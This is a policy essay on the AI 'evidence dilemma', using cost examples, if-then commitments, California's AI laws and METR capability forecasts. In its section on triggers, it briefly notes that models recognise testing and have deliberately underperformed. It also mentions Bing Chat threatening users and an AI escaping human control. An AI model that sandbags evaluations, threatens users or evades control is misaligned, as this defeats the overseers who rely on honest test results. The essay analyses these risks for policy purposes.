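Public communication has blurred the idea further. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), tells readers that by the time enough data exists, the technology may have moved on. Out-of-date evidence is a reason to test more often, which is a different problem from a closing window for action, a reason to regulate sooner. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know", which is hard to reconcile with the report's point that evidence comes late. The article gives a separate reason for his call not to wait,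 saying that governments and people will have less say in the outcome the further AI advances without shared rules.

### The argument step by step

The first of the dilemma's four premises is that capabilities change quickly. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

Second, evidence about risks comes slowly, partly because the science is immature. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so standard tests would not have revealed the problem. Secrecy also slows the evidence, because companies know what went wrong during development and have stronger models in-house than the public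 can use. Outsiders can't replicate the work because the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

The evidence dilemma doesn't apply to every risk. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Governments may disagree about how to respond to deepfakes, but they can't attribute that disagreement to a lack of evidence.

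The third premise is that early action can entrench bad measures. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Such a threshold doesn't count the extra compute that newer models use to answer a question. Once companies and regulators have built their procedures around a threshold, replacing it takes time.

Waiting for evidence can mean acting too late to prevent harm. If a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download and the model later proves dangerous, nobody can recall every copy. Problems in closed models are easier to fix, but even a repair can disrupt hospitals, banks and schools when they all depend on the same few models.

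If all four premises are true, a government can make a mistake by acting early or by waiting, but the two mistakes may not be equally likely or equally bad. The UN panel's conclusion also depends on a fifth premise, that the last chance to act comes before the evidence is clear. This may be true of a downloadable model that helps people make a pathogen, but it is much less likely to be true of job losses, because a government can still retrain and support workers after the losses begin.

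### Why the pace matters

Suppose researchers need one year from the first warning signs to demonstrate a risk convincingly, and legislators need two more to pass and enforce a law. Suppose also that the risk becomes severe once AI can complete tasks 16 times as long as it could when the signs appeared, which takes four doublings.

| Doubling time | Time until the risk is severe | When the law takes effect |
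|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 96 months | 60 months early |
| 7 months | 28 months | 8 months late |
| 4 months | 16 months | 20 months late |

The doubling times of four and seven months are the ends of the UN panel's range, and the other figures are invented. With these figures, a government can safely wait for the evidence if the doubling time is longer than nine months. A sceptic who expects a marked slowdown can accept all the assessments' claims about slow science and slow legislatures and still conclude that there is no dilemma.

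If AI capabilities grow gradually, waiting for evidence does little harm, because new dangers would appear slowly enough for governments to learn from small accidents before large ones became possible. Waiting usually does some harm, though, since scams and deepfakes will continue to hurt people even if AI never improves again.

Rapid capability growth makes early laws more urgent but also less effective. A rule written for today's chatbots may do little about the autonomous systems in use two years later. Someone who expects acceleration therefore has reason to act early while distrusting detailed rules.

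### Collingridge and the precautionary principle

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are obvious, changing the technology has become expensive and slow. His cases included lead in petrol, which was hard to remove partly because manufacturers had designed engines to need it and refineries had invested in supplying it.

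In Collingridge's account, control becomes difficult because other things come to depend on the technology, which can happen even if the technology hardly improves. If hospitals and tax offices spend ten years building their work around today's AI, a government that waits will find it hard to change course, even if capabilities have reached a plateau. His argument therefore limits the claim that waiting does little harm when growth is gradual. It applies to slow adoption of a mature technology, while the safety reports mainly concern sudden new abilities.

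Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, with monitoring to find mistakes quickly and enough flexibility to fix them cheaply. For AI, this would favour rules that expire or that a regulator can update without a new act of parliament.

The precautionary principle, by contrast, favors early action. In the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. But nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the damage is.

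Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever introduces a technology. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that, applied consistently, they forbid every option, because regulation also creates risks. A strict AI law might delay a medical discovery, for example. Nassim Taleb and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty in 2014 by reserving the principle for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm to an entire system. That would cover an AI that permanently escaped human control but not a temporary rise in fraud.

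### An example with costs

In this invented example, a government can take a protective measure now at a cost of 10. If AI progress is gradual, the measure proves unnecessary. If progress is rapid, the measure reduces the resulting loss from 100 to 10.

| Choice | Cost if progress is gradual | Cost if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

Let *p* be the probability of rapid progress. The average cost of acting is 10 + 10*p*, and the average cost of waiting is 100*p*. Acting is cheaper when

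10 + 10*p* < 100*p*, or *p* > 1/9, which is about 11%.

The superforecasters' 8% and the experts' 20% in METR's pilot study fall on opposite sides of this threshold. Their forecasts were for an extreme acceleration before 2029, so the figures only illustrate the point. At 8%, acting costs 10.8 on average and waiting costs 8, so the government should wait. At 20%, acting costs 12 and waiting costs 20, so it should act. Both groups considered rapid progress unlikely, but a summary limited to that point would have omitted a difference large enough to reverse the decision.

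Waiting by mistake also does more harm than acting by mistake. A government that acts when the true probability is 8% loses 2.8 on average compared with waiting, while one that waits when the true probability is 20% loses 8 on average compared with acting. If officials have no idea which group to believe, they can use the midpoint of 14%, which favours acting.

In general, the threshold is *c*/(*L* − *r*), where *c* is the cost of the measure, *L* is the loss without it and *r* is the loss that remains with it.

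| Change to the example | Threshold | Best choice at 8% | Best choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Wait | Act |
| The measure costs 5 | 6% | Act | Act |
| The measure costs 20 | 22% | Wait | Wait |
| The measure becomes outdated and only reduces the loss to 60 | 25% | Wait | Wait |
| Waiting also costs 5 under gradual progress, and the measure prevents this | 6% | Act | Act |

The general formula doesn't cover the last row, because it assumes that waiting costs nothing under gradual progress.

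The published dilemma describes the four outcomes in words but gives none of these numbers, so it is compatible with every row of the table and an official can't derive a policy from it. That restraint suits bodies that aren't supposed to recommend policy. But it would help to say, even roughly, whether a typical early measure costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. The answer may differ between measures. A requirement to report accidents could pass the test at 8%, while a ban on training larger models might fail it at 20%.

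### Choosing without a probability

Decision theorists have rules for people who don't trust any estimate of *p*. One is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. In the original example, a government that acts has a regret of 10 if progress is gradual, and one that waits has a regret of 80 if progress is rapid, because it pays 100 when it could have paid 20. The other two outcomes involve no regret, so the rule favours acting.

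With two choices and two outcomes, minimising the largest regret always gives the same answer as assuming that the outcomes are equally likely. In the example, it favours any measure that costs less than 45, which is also the limit for someone who believes that *p* is 50%, a probability far higher than either group's forecast. So although the rule can be applied without estimating a probability, it doesn't offer a way out of the dilemma for people who think that the future of AI is too uncertain for probabilities.

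The rule also depends heavily on which outcomes the official includes. If she adds a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 that an expensive measure could mostly prevent, the rule will recommend the measure even if the catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance. Critics would reasonably say that whoever imagines the worst disaster decides the policy. The rule is more sensible when all the outcomes are at least moderately likely, but deciding whether they are again requires a rough judgement of probability.

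### Standards of evidence that delay the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to the idea that governments should wait for strong evidence before they regulate. They argue mainly that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing, because companies hold much of it and have no duty to share it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.

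They also argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, engineers neglected safety warnings partly because the space shuttle had launched successfully nine times. If AI can fail as suddenly, a good record so far is weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for evidence with the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three anonymous quotations about the need for more proof and invite readers to guess the sources: a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about an AI bill. The quotations are strikingly similar, but that doesn't show the 2024 letter was wrong, because people can make the same argument for good and bad causes. The more useful lesson is that fossil fuel companies misled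 the public while their internal reports predicted severe harm, so a duty to disclose might have shortened the debate.

A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors called for a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its proposed milestones too vague, and criticised it for not disclosing that five of its authors had company affiliations.

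The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In the worked example, a more expensive measure is justified only if rapid progress is more probable, so it is reasonable to demand more evidence for policies that commit a government to a lot. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that make companies document and disclose their work, which commit a government to much less. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do more to meet them.

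### Policies that generate evidence

Bommasani and 19 co-authors, several of whom had also worked on the 2024 article, took a similar position in *Science* in July 2025. They cited the evidence dilemma from the safety report and replied that policymakers should not remain idle, because policy can speed up the evidence. This time they listed their commercial interests and made specific proposals. Governments should:

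- encourage developers to test models before release, with help from outside evaluators
- require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials
- monitor the harm that AI does once people are using it
- protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

The last proposal addresses an obstacle to measuring how easily criminals could misuse a model. Researchers often have to bypass the model's safeguards, which breaks most developers' terms of service, so they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

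The worked example shows why people who disagree about the pace of progress might agree on such policies. Suppose the government could learn in advance whether progress would be gradual or rapid. It would then pay nothing in the first case and 20 in the second. For people who put the chance of rapid progress at 8%, this lowers the average cost from 8 to 1.6, so the information is worth 6.4. For people who put it at 20%, the average cost falls from 12 to 4, so the information is worth 8. The two groups would make opposite decisions about the measure itself, but would pay similar amounts for a reliable warning.

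Real information will be worth less, because it is never perfect and may come too late. The policies also have drawbacks. Testing and reporting take staff time, and disclosure can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The *Science* article acknowledges some of this by asking for transparency rules that don't unduly burden developers. A government could also use evidence-gathering as an excuse to put off a harder decision indefinitely.

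The proposals would reveal more about what current models can do and what harm they cause, but none would directly measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters to the dispute over pace. A government could fill this gap by asking leading companies to report, for example, how much of their research AI does without human help and how long their experiments take.

According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They add that it is too early to know how useful these measures will be.

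### The objection to acting on weak evidence

Some critics worry instead that governments will regulate based on speculation. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate.

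Their argument applies to the "evidence dilemma", though none of them was writing about that phrase. If slow evidence becomes a reason to act, a lack of evidence can start to count in favour of regulation. Almost any feared technology would then qualify for regulation, since critics can always say that proof will come too late. The UN panel's version is more open to this objection than the safety reports' because it includes so little about the harm a bad law can do.

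The best reply is that the full dilemma favours neither acting early nor waiting. It includes the danger of acting on weak evidence as well as the danger of waiting too long, and a government that takes both seriously will reject expensive measures against very unlikely harms. The demand for evidence of marginal risk is also hard to meet in practice, because outsiders can't estimate how much a model adds to existing risks without testing it thoroughly, and companies decide how much access to give them.

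Narayanan and Kapoor's point is harder to answer, because if no estimate of *p* means anything, the calculation with costs can't be done. But the lack of data would undermine a confident forecast of slow progress as much as a forecast of catastrophe. The objection also may not apply to the pace of capability growth, for which forecasters have several years of measurements. The lack of data would also strengthen the argument for measures that don't depend on *p*.

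### Measures that pay off at any pace

Improving society's resilience, meaning its ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm, may be such a measure. A hospital that keeps offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI system carried it out. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon, with or without a chatbot's help. The *Science* article argues for strengthening such defences because many of the risks are poorly controlled even without AI.

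In the worked example, suppose a measure costs 10 and saves 12 even if progress is gradual, because it stops ordinary criminals. If it works at least as well under rapid progress, it is worth buying whatever the value of *p*. It would pass a stress test against several scenarios for the same reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will transform society quickly, also favour resilience. People who expect rapid progress can support the same spending without settling the dispute first.

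Bengio and colleagues report little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against AI-related harms, and many of these measures are still at an early stage. Tools that find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Protecting one system may not help if another system it depends on fails. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

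The pace of progress also affects how much resilience a country needs. Better backups may be enough for a gradual rise in cyberattacks, while a sudden one could require thousands of additional specialists. The last specialists hired would be useful only under rapid progress, so the decision to hire them also depends on *p*. It is hard to think of any backup system that would help much if a highly capable AI system permanently escaped human control.

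### If-then commitments

Another option is to agree now on what to do later. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government specifies a capability or risk and the action it will take if tests detect it. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer will strengthen its security and monitor how people use the model. The *Science* article points out that such agreements let people work together on the response even if they disagree about when the evidence will appear. A sceptic about rapid progress can sign because she doesn't expect the condition to be met for years.

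Companies have put many of these commitments in their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage serious risks from their most advanced models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks varied widely in how they required companies to respond to risks. At the highest risk level, Meta's required the company to stop development, while NVIDIA's required a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee.

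The 2025 safety report distinguishes between commitments that take effect when there is evidence of danger and those that require evidence of safety before release. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the first kind lets the developer carry on while the second requires it to add safeguards or wait. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 were applying the second, stricter standard.

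How much an if-then commitment helps depends on whether the warning arrives in time. Suppose that in the worked example a trigger costs nothing, never gives a false alarm and detects rapid progress early enough in half of cases. At a 20% chance of rapid progress, the average cost is

0.2 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 12,

which is the same as the cost of acting now. An official who believes the experts' figure should therefore prefer the trigger only if it works more than half the time. At 8%, acting now was already the worse choice, and the trigger lowers the average cost of waiting from 8 to 4.8.

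There are good reasons to doubt that current triggers are reliable. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and in experiments some have deliberately underperformed. The United Nations panel says that developers define their own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or external checks. A company that is losing customers to a competitor has an incentive to interpret a borderline result in its own favour.

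Faster progress makes the problem harder. If a company tests its systems every six months, the length of the tasks they can do grows 1.8-fold between tests if it doubles every seven months, and 2.8-fold if it doubles every four. The company then has to test more often or set its threshold well below the dangerous level. Governments have an additional delay, because an if-then law needs a regulator with the staff and legal power to respond at once. Legislators would have to provide both before the condition is met, so they can't postpone all the costs.

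### The dilemma in California

The dilemma arose in California in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces part of his veto message. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In effect, he asked for better evidence about the pace of progress.

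Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. They acknowledge an "evidence dilemma", which Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* explains as the challenge of governing systems without a large body of scientific evidence. That explanation covers the lack of evidence but leaves out both dangers. According to CDO Magazine, the experts also stressed that inaction could lock in unsafe norms, an argument close to Collingridge's, and recommended policies that generate evidence.

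Eight of these authors also signed the *Science* article a month later, and two of them, Bommasani and Scott Singer, joined the writing group for the 2026 safety report. The phrase has therefore spread partly through the same people.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to implement the experts' recommendations with "a very light-touch approach". The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does much more to produce evidence than to restrict what companies may build. The dilemma gave legislators a respectable argument for this compromise, although political and commercial opposition to SB 1047 probably mattered at least as much.

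Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two similar state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as enacted by August 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Later in August, the California legislature approved SB 813, which would create a system of independent risk assessments (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026). Independent assessors could check whether a company has reached one of its own thresholds.

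These laws do not settle how much weight to give the risks. In another text, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for now but potentially catastrophic or even existential, and asks how the legislature should weigh them. To answer, legislators would need at least rough estimates of probability and cost, which the official assessments they consult on the dilemma do not provide.

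## How the published statements compare with later progress

By late 2026 there was enough new evidence to check some of what the assessments had published about the pace of progress. Such evidence can disprove a dated forecast, or a set of scenarios if events fall outside the range it covers, but no test score could disprove a statement that experts disagree.

Counting only errors would favor the vaguest text, so it is more useful to compare what each text would have led an official to prepare for. In May 2024, Bengio's interim report said that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome in the near future. Progress sped up instead. The report described those experts' view accurately, but anyone who trusted them prepared for the wrong outcome.

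### Software tasks at matching success rates

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, based on an 80% success rate. In June, GO-Science put the figure at 12 hours, based on a 50% success rate. The different success rates account for a factor of about five in this 24-fold difference, and progress accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

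To keep the comparison consistent, the table starts from the safety report's figures for 2025, dated to August, and assumes the seven-month doubling time the report relied on.

| Success rate | Figure for 2025 | Seven-month doubling predicts | METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 4.5 hours by February 2026 | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 5 hours by March 2026 | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
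| 80% | 30 minutes | 1 hour by March 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The measurements are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives one of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos. But even the low ends are above the predictions, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. METR's switch to a new set of tasks in January may explain some of it.

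Bengio and colleagues had projected that AI would manage software tasks of several days, at 80% success, by 2030 if it kept improving at the same rate. The rate changed, so strictly speaking the projection has not failed, but readers who relied on it would have planned for the wrong year. Task length must double 4.4 more times to go from 3 hours to 64 hours, or eight working days. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach that level in autumn 2028, or in summer 2027 at the faster rate reported in November 2026.

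The November figures come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figures are usually for 50%.

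A doubling time of 3.6 months is just below the United Nations panel's range of four to seven months. The difference is small enough to come from the method of analysis, but its effect compounds. Over 48 months, task length grows about 10,000-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months, compared with 4,096-fold if it doubles every four months.

Cotra's own forecast included a date and numbers, so readers can see that it was too low and by roughly how much. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had already raised her median because she suspected that growth had sped up. By 5 March, ten months before the deadline, she considered the forecast much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of her range.

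### Test tasks and real work

All these comparisons depend on METR's measure, which is less reliable for long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates. This is good evidence for one premise of the evidence dilemma, that it is hard for measurement to keep up with capability.

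Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The improvement that Bengio and colleagues highlighted for 2025, from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, lies almost entirely within the range where difficulty barely rose. The later growth from 2.5 to 12 hours is probably more impressive because it lies beyond that range.

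METR's time horizon trend seems more trustworthy than any single estimate within it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's strongest human testers attempted the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could also distort the doubling time.

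A bigger problem for anyone planning policy is that METR's test tasks are tidier than ordinary work. METR says that models perform substantially worse when people, rather than a computer, judge the work as a whole. In November it included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for its own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the AI designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard on the design task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

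Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. With 80% success, AI could complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. If Naam is right, AI in late 2026 was less reliable on real research work than the safety report's half-hour figure suggested it had been on test tasks a year earlier.

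The multiples of 33 and 41 are less certain than the figures in minutes, because Naam had no METR measurements for those models and inferred them from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. He also discusses the objections that some of the tasks staff assigned may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. These uncertainties do not close the gap between 16 minutes and a week. An official who based plans on the time horizon alone would have been well prepared for AI that writes and tests software, but might have expected it to take over whole jobs much sooner than the evidence supports.

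### The FrontierMath forecasts

The FrontierMath forecast has proved the least accurate of those in the 2026 safety report. The median forecast from experts surveyed in 2025 was a score of 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030. The best score in autumn 2025 was about 25%, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. By July 2026 the United Nations panel was reporting 88%. AI had gained about 63 points in about nine months, more than the roughly 50 points the experts had expected over five years.

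Results should exceed a median forecast about half the time, so one high score doesn't prove that the experts were careless. The timing reflects worse on them, because AI reached the level they expected for 2030 more than four years early. But this is only one test, and the same experts might have forecast results on others more accurately.

FrontierMath scores aren't always comparable, because the problems come in tiers of difficulty. The forecast and the panel's 88% both refer to FrontierMath, which usually means the first three tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, but on a second version of Tier 4, the hardest set. That score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, though a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems would almost certainly pass 75% on the easier ones. The starting point is also uncertain, since Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the best score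 at the beginning of 2025 at about 10% and the panel put it at 19%.

An official who believed the forecast would have waited until the end of the decade to make any decision that depended on AI doing expert mathematics. The statement that progress could accelerate dramatically would have misled her less, but it would not have given her a reason to act in 2026.

### What remains of the OECD's stalled scenario

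In the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 succeed half the time on software tasks of 4 hours and mathematics problems of 3 hours. The software figure was already out of date when the OECD published it in February 2026. In January, AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, had described Claude Opus 4.5 as succeeding half the time on tasks of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence in October 2025, and the figure was overtaken within two months.

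Progress in mathematics has also gone beyond the published description. Hobbs and colleagues describe the stalled systems as capable of "some university level mathematics". FrontierMath problems take experts hours or days to solve, and OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve long-standing open problems.

It is less clear that progress also exceeded the faster scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues published figures only for mid-2030, but their growth rules imply values for earlier dates. The table counts from the end of October 2025.

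| Scenario | Implied 50% horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | At most 4 hours |
| Progress slows | 6 to 7 hours |
| Progress continues | 8 hours |
| Progress accelerates | 9 hours |

The three OECD scenarios in which the horizon grows are almost indistinguishable after 13 months, and the reported horizon of one working week is more than four times as long as in the fastest of them. If the true horizon were shorter by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, it would be about 17 hours, still nearly twice the fastest scenario's figure. On this measure, the 2026 figure is above all the OECD's scenarios. They could still prove accurate, because they describe 2030 and growth could slow enough to bring the horizon back into their range.

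Other parts of the stalled scenario have held up better. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that AI would still struggle with novel, real-world problems and depend on people for context and review, which is close to what METR, Hong and Naam found. In one variant of the scenario, "AI as a Narrow Tool", systems get much better at mathematics and coding, but the gains don't carry over to other work. The variant wrongly assumes that systems can't link steps together over long periods, but its division between checkable and uncheckable work matches the evidence of late 2026 better than anything in the main scenario. Test scores in software and mathematics can't show whether the scenario is right about robots, social skills or memory.

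A later slowdown is also possible. METR has seen no sign that growth in the time horizon is slowing, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data then lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. Hobbs and colleagues give a specific reason to expect a slowdown. Developers have been able to rapidly increase the compute used to train models to reason because it started as a small share of the total. Once it approaches the whole training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. They expected this to happen by 2026, so growth could slow soon.

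A slowdown now would start from a much higher level. If the horizon stayed at a working week until 2030, the result for software would be close to the OECD's 48 hours for "Progress Slows". An official planning for a plateau should therefore use the arguments for the stalled scenario but not its numbers.

### How the writers adapted

Two short supplements to the January 2025 safety report, called Key Updates, came out in October and November 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the Chair and the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, explained that AI was changing too fast for a single annual report to capture.

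Their article contains a judgement missing from the executive summary they published four months later. They observed that the gains of 2025 had come largely without bigger training runs, which suggested to them that developers had more improvements left to find and that capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". In the 2026 summary they wrote that trends are "consistent with continued improvement", then listed a plateau, steady growth and acceleration as plausible without ranking them. The change is understandable, since the opinion article represents three people and the report has more than 100 contributors. But the three have been right so far, and an official would have learned more from their judgement than from the summary's unranked list.

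The article also warned about speed, reporting that the 50% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, doubling about every four months. Starting from 2.5 hours in August, that rate gives about 7 hours by February 2026, which is well within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The six-year trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, gives 4.5 hours, which is outside the interval. There were good reasons to prefer the six-year trend to one measured over seven months, but the article could have included both projections.

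GO-Science adapted its 2026 scenarios by raising the lowest level of capability and describing outcomes in 2030 instead of tracking individual models, which it expected to become outdated quickly. In Slow Burn, the least advanced scenario, AI completes days-long checkable tasks in 2030. By November 2026, five months after publication, the best systems had roughly reached that level on METR's tests. They may not have reached it in everyday use, and Slow Burn describes much else, but officials shouldn't assume its software abilities are still four years away.

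### Whether breadth was a strength

Defenders of the broad statements can point out that the precise ones underestimated progress. The FrontierMath medians were far too low, and the seven-month doubling was too slow. If Bengio and colleagues had adopted the median expert's view, they would probably have made the same mistakes with more authority. By listing acceleration alongside the other possible paths, they at least told readers not to rule it out.

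The same list would also have been consistent with progress stopping in January 2026. The Brier score can show what is lost by treating the three paths as equally likely. It can cover several outcomes by adding the squared error on each, and lower is better. The table compares three readers: one who gives each path equal probability, one who only thinks a slowdown is unlikely (10% slower, 45% steady, 45% faster), and one who expects steady growth (10% slower, 70% steady, 20% faster).

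| What happens | All equally likely | Slowdown unlikely | Steady growth favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0.67 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Steady | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Faster | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.14 |

The first reader spreads her probability evenly across the three paths, so she gets the same score whatever happens. She avoids the large penalty that the third reader receives when progress accelerates, which is some reason to favor an even spread. But the second reader also avoids that penalty, and she scores better than the first on two of the three paths. Her view, which is roughly the one in the October article, requires only judging one path less likely than the others, not predicting an acceleration.

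The United Nations report carries the opposite risk. The panel described only one path, continued rapid progress, and so far progress has remained rapid. If investment falls or reasoning methods stop producing gains in 2027, readers of this report will be less prepared than readers of the other assessments.

Avoiding false statements therefore does not seem enough to make an assessment successful. An assessment also fails its readers if they spend effort on a future that the evidence had already excluded, or if it mentions the outcome without indicating when to expect it. By that standard, the OECD's stalled scenario failed on software and mathematics, and the safety report's summary was weak on timing. The FrontierMath forecast also failed, but its error was more useful because it gives readers grounds to adjust the same experts' next test-score forecast upwards.

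The pilot study's forecast about whether six years of AI progress will occur within two years, before 2029, is still unresolved. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic twofold. That finding covers only one company, and six years of progress in two would require a threefold speedup sustained for two years.
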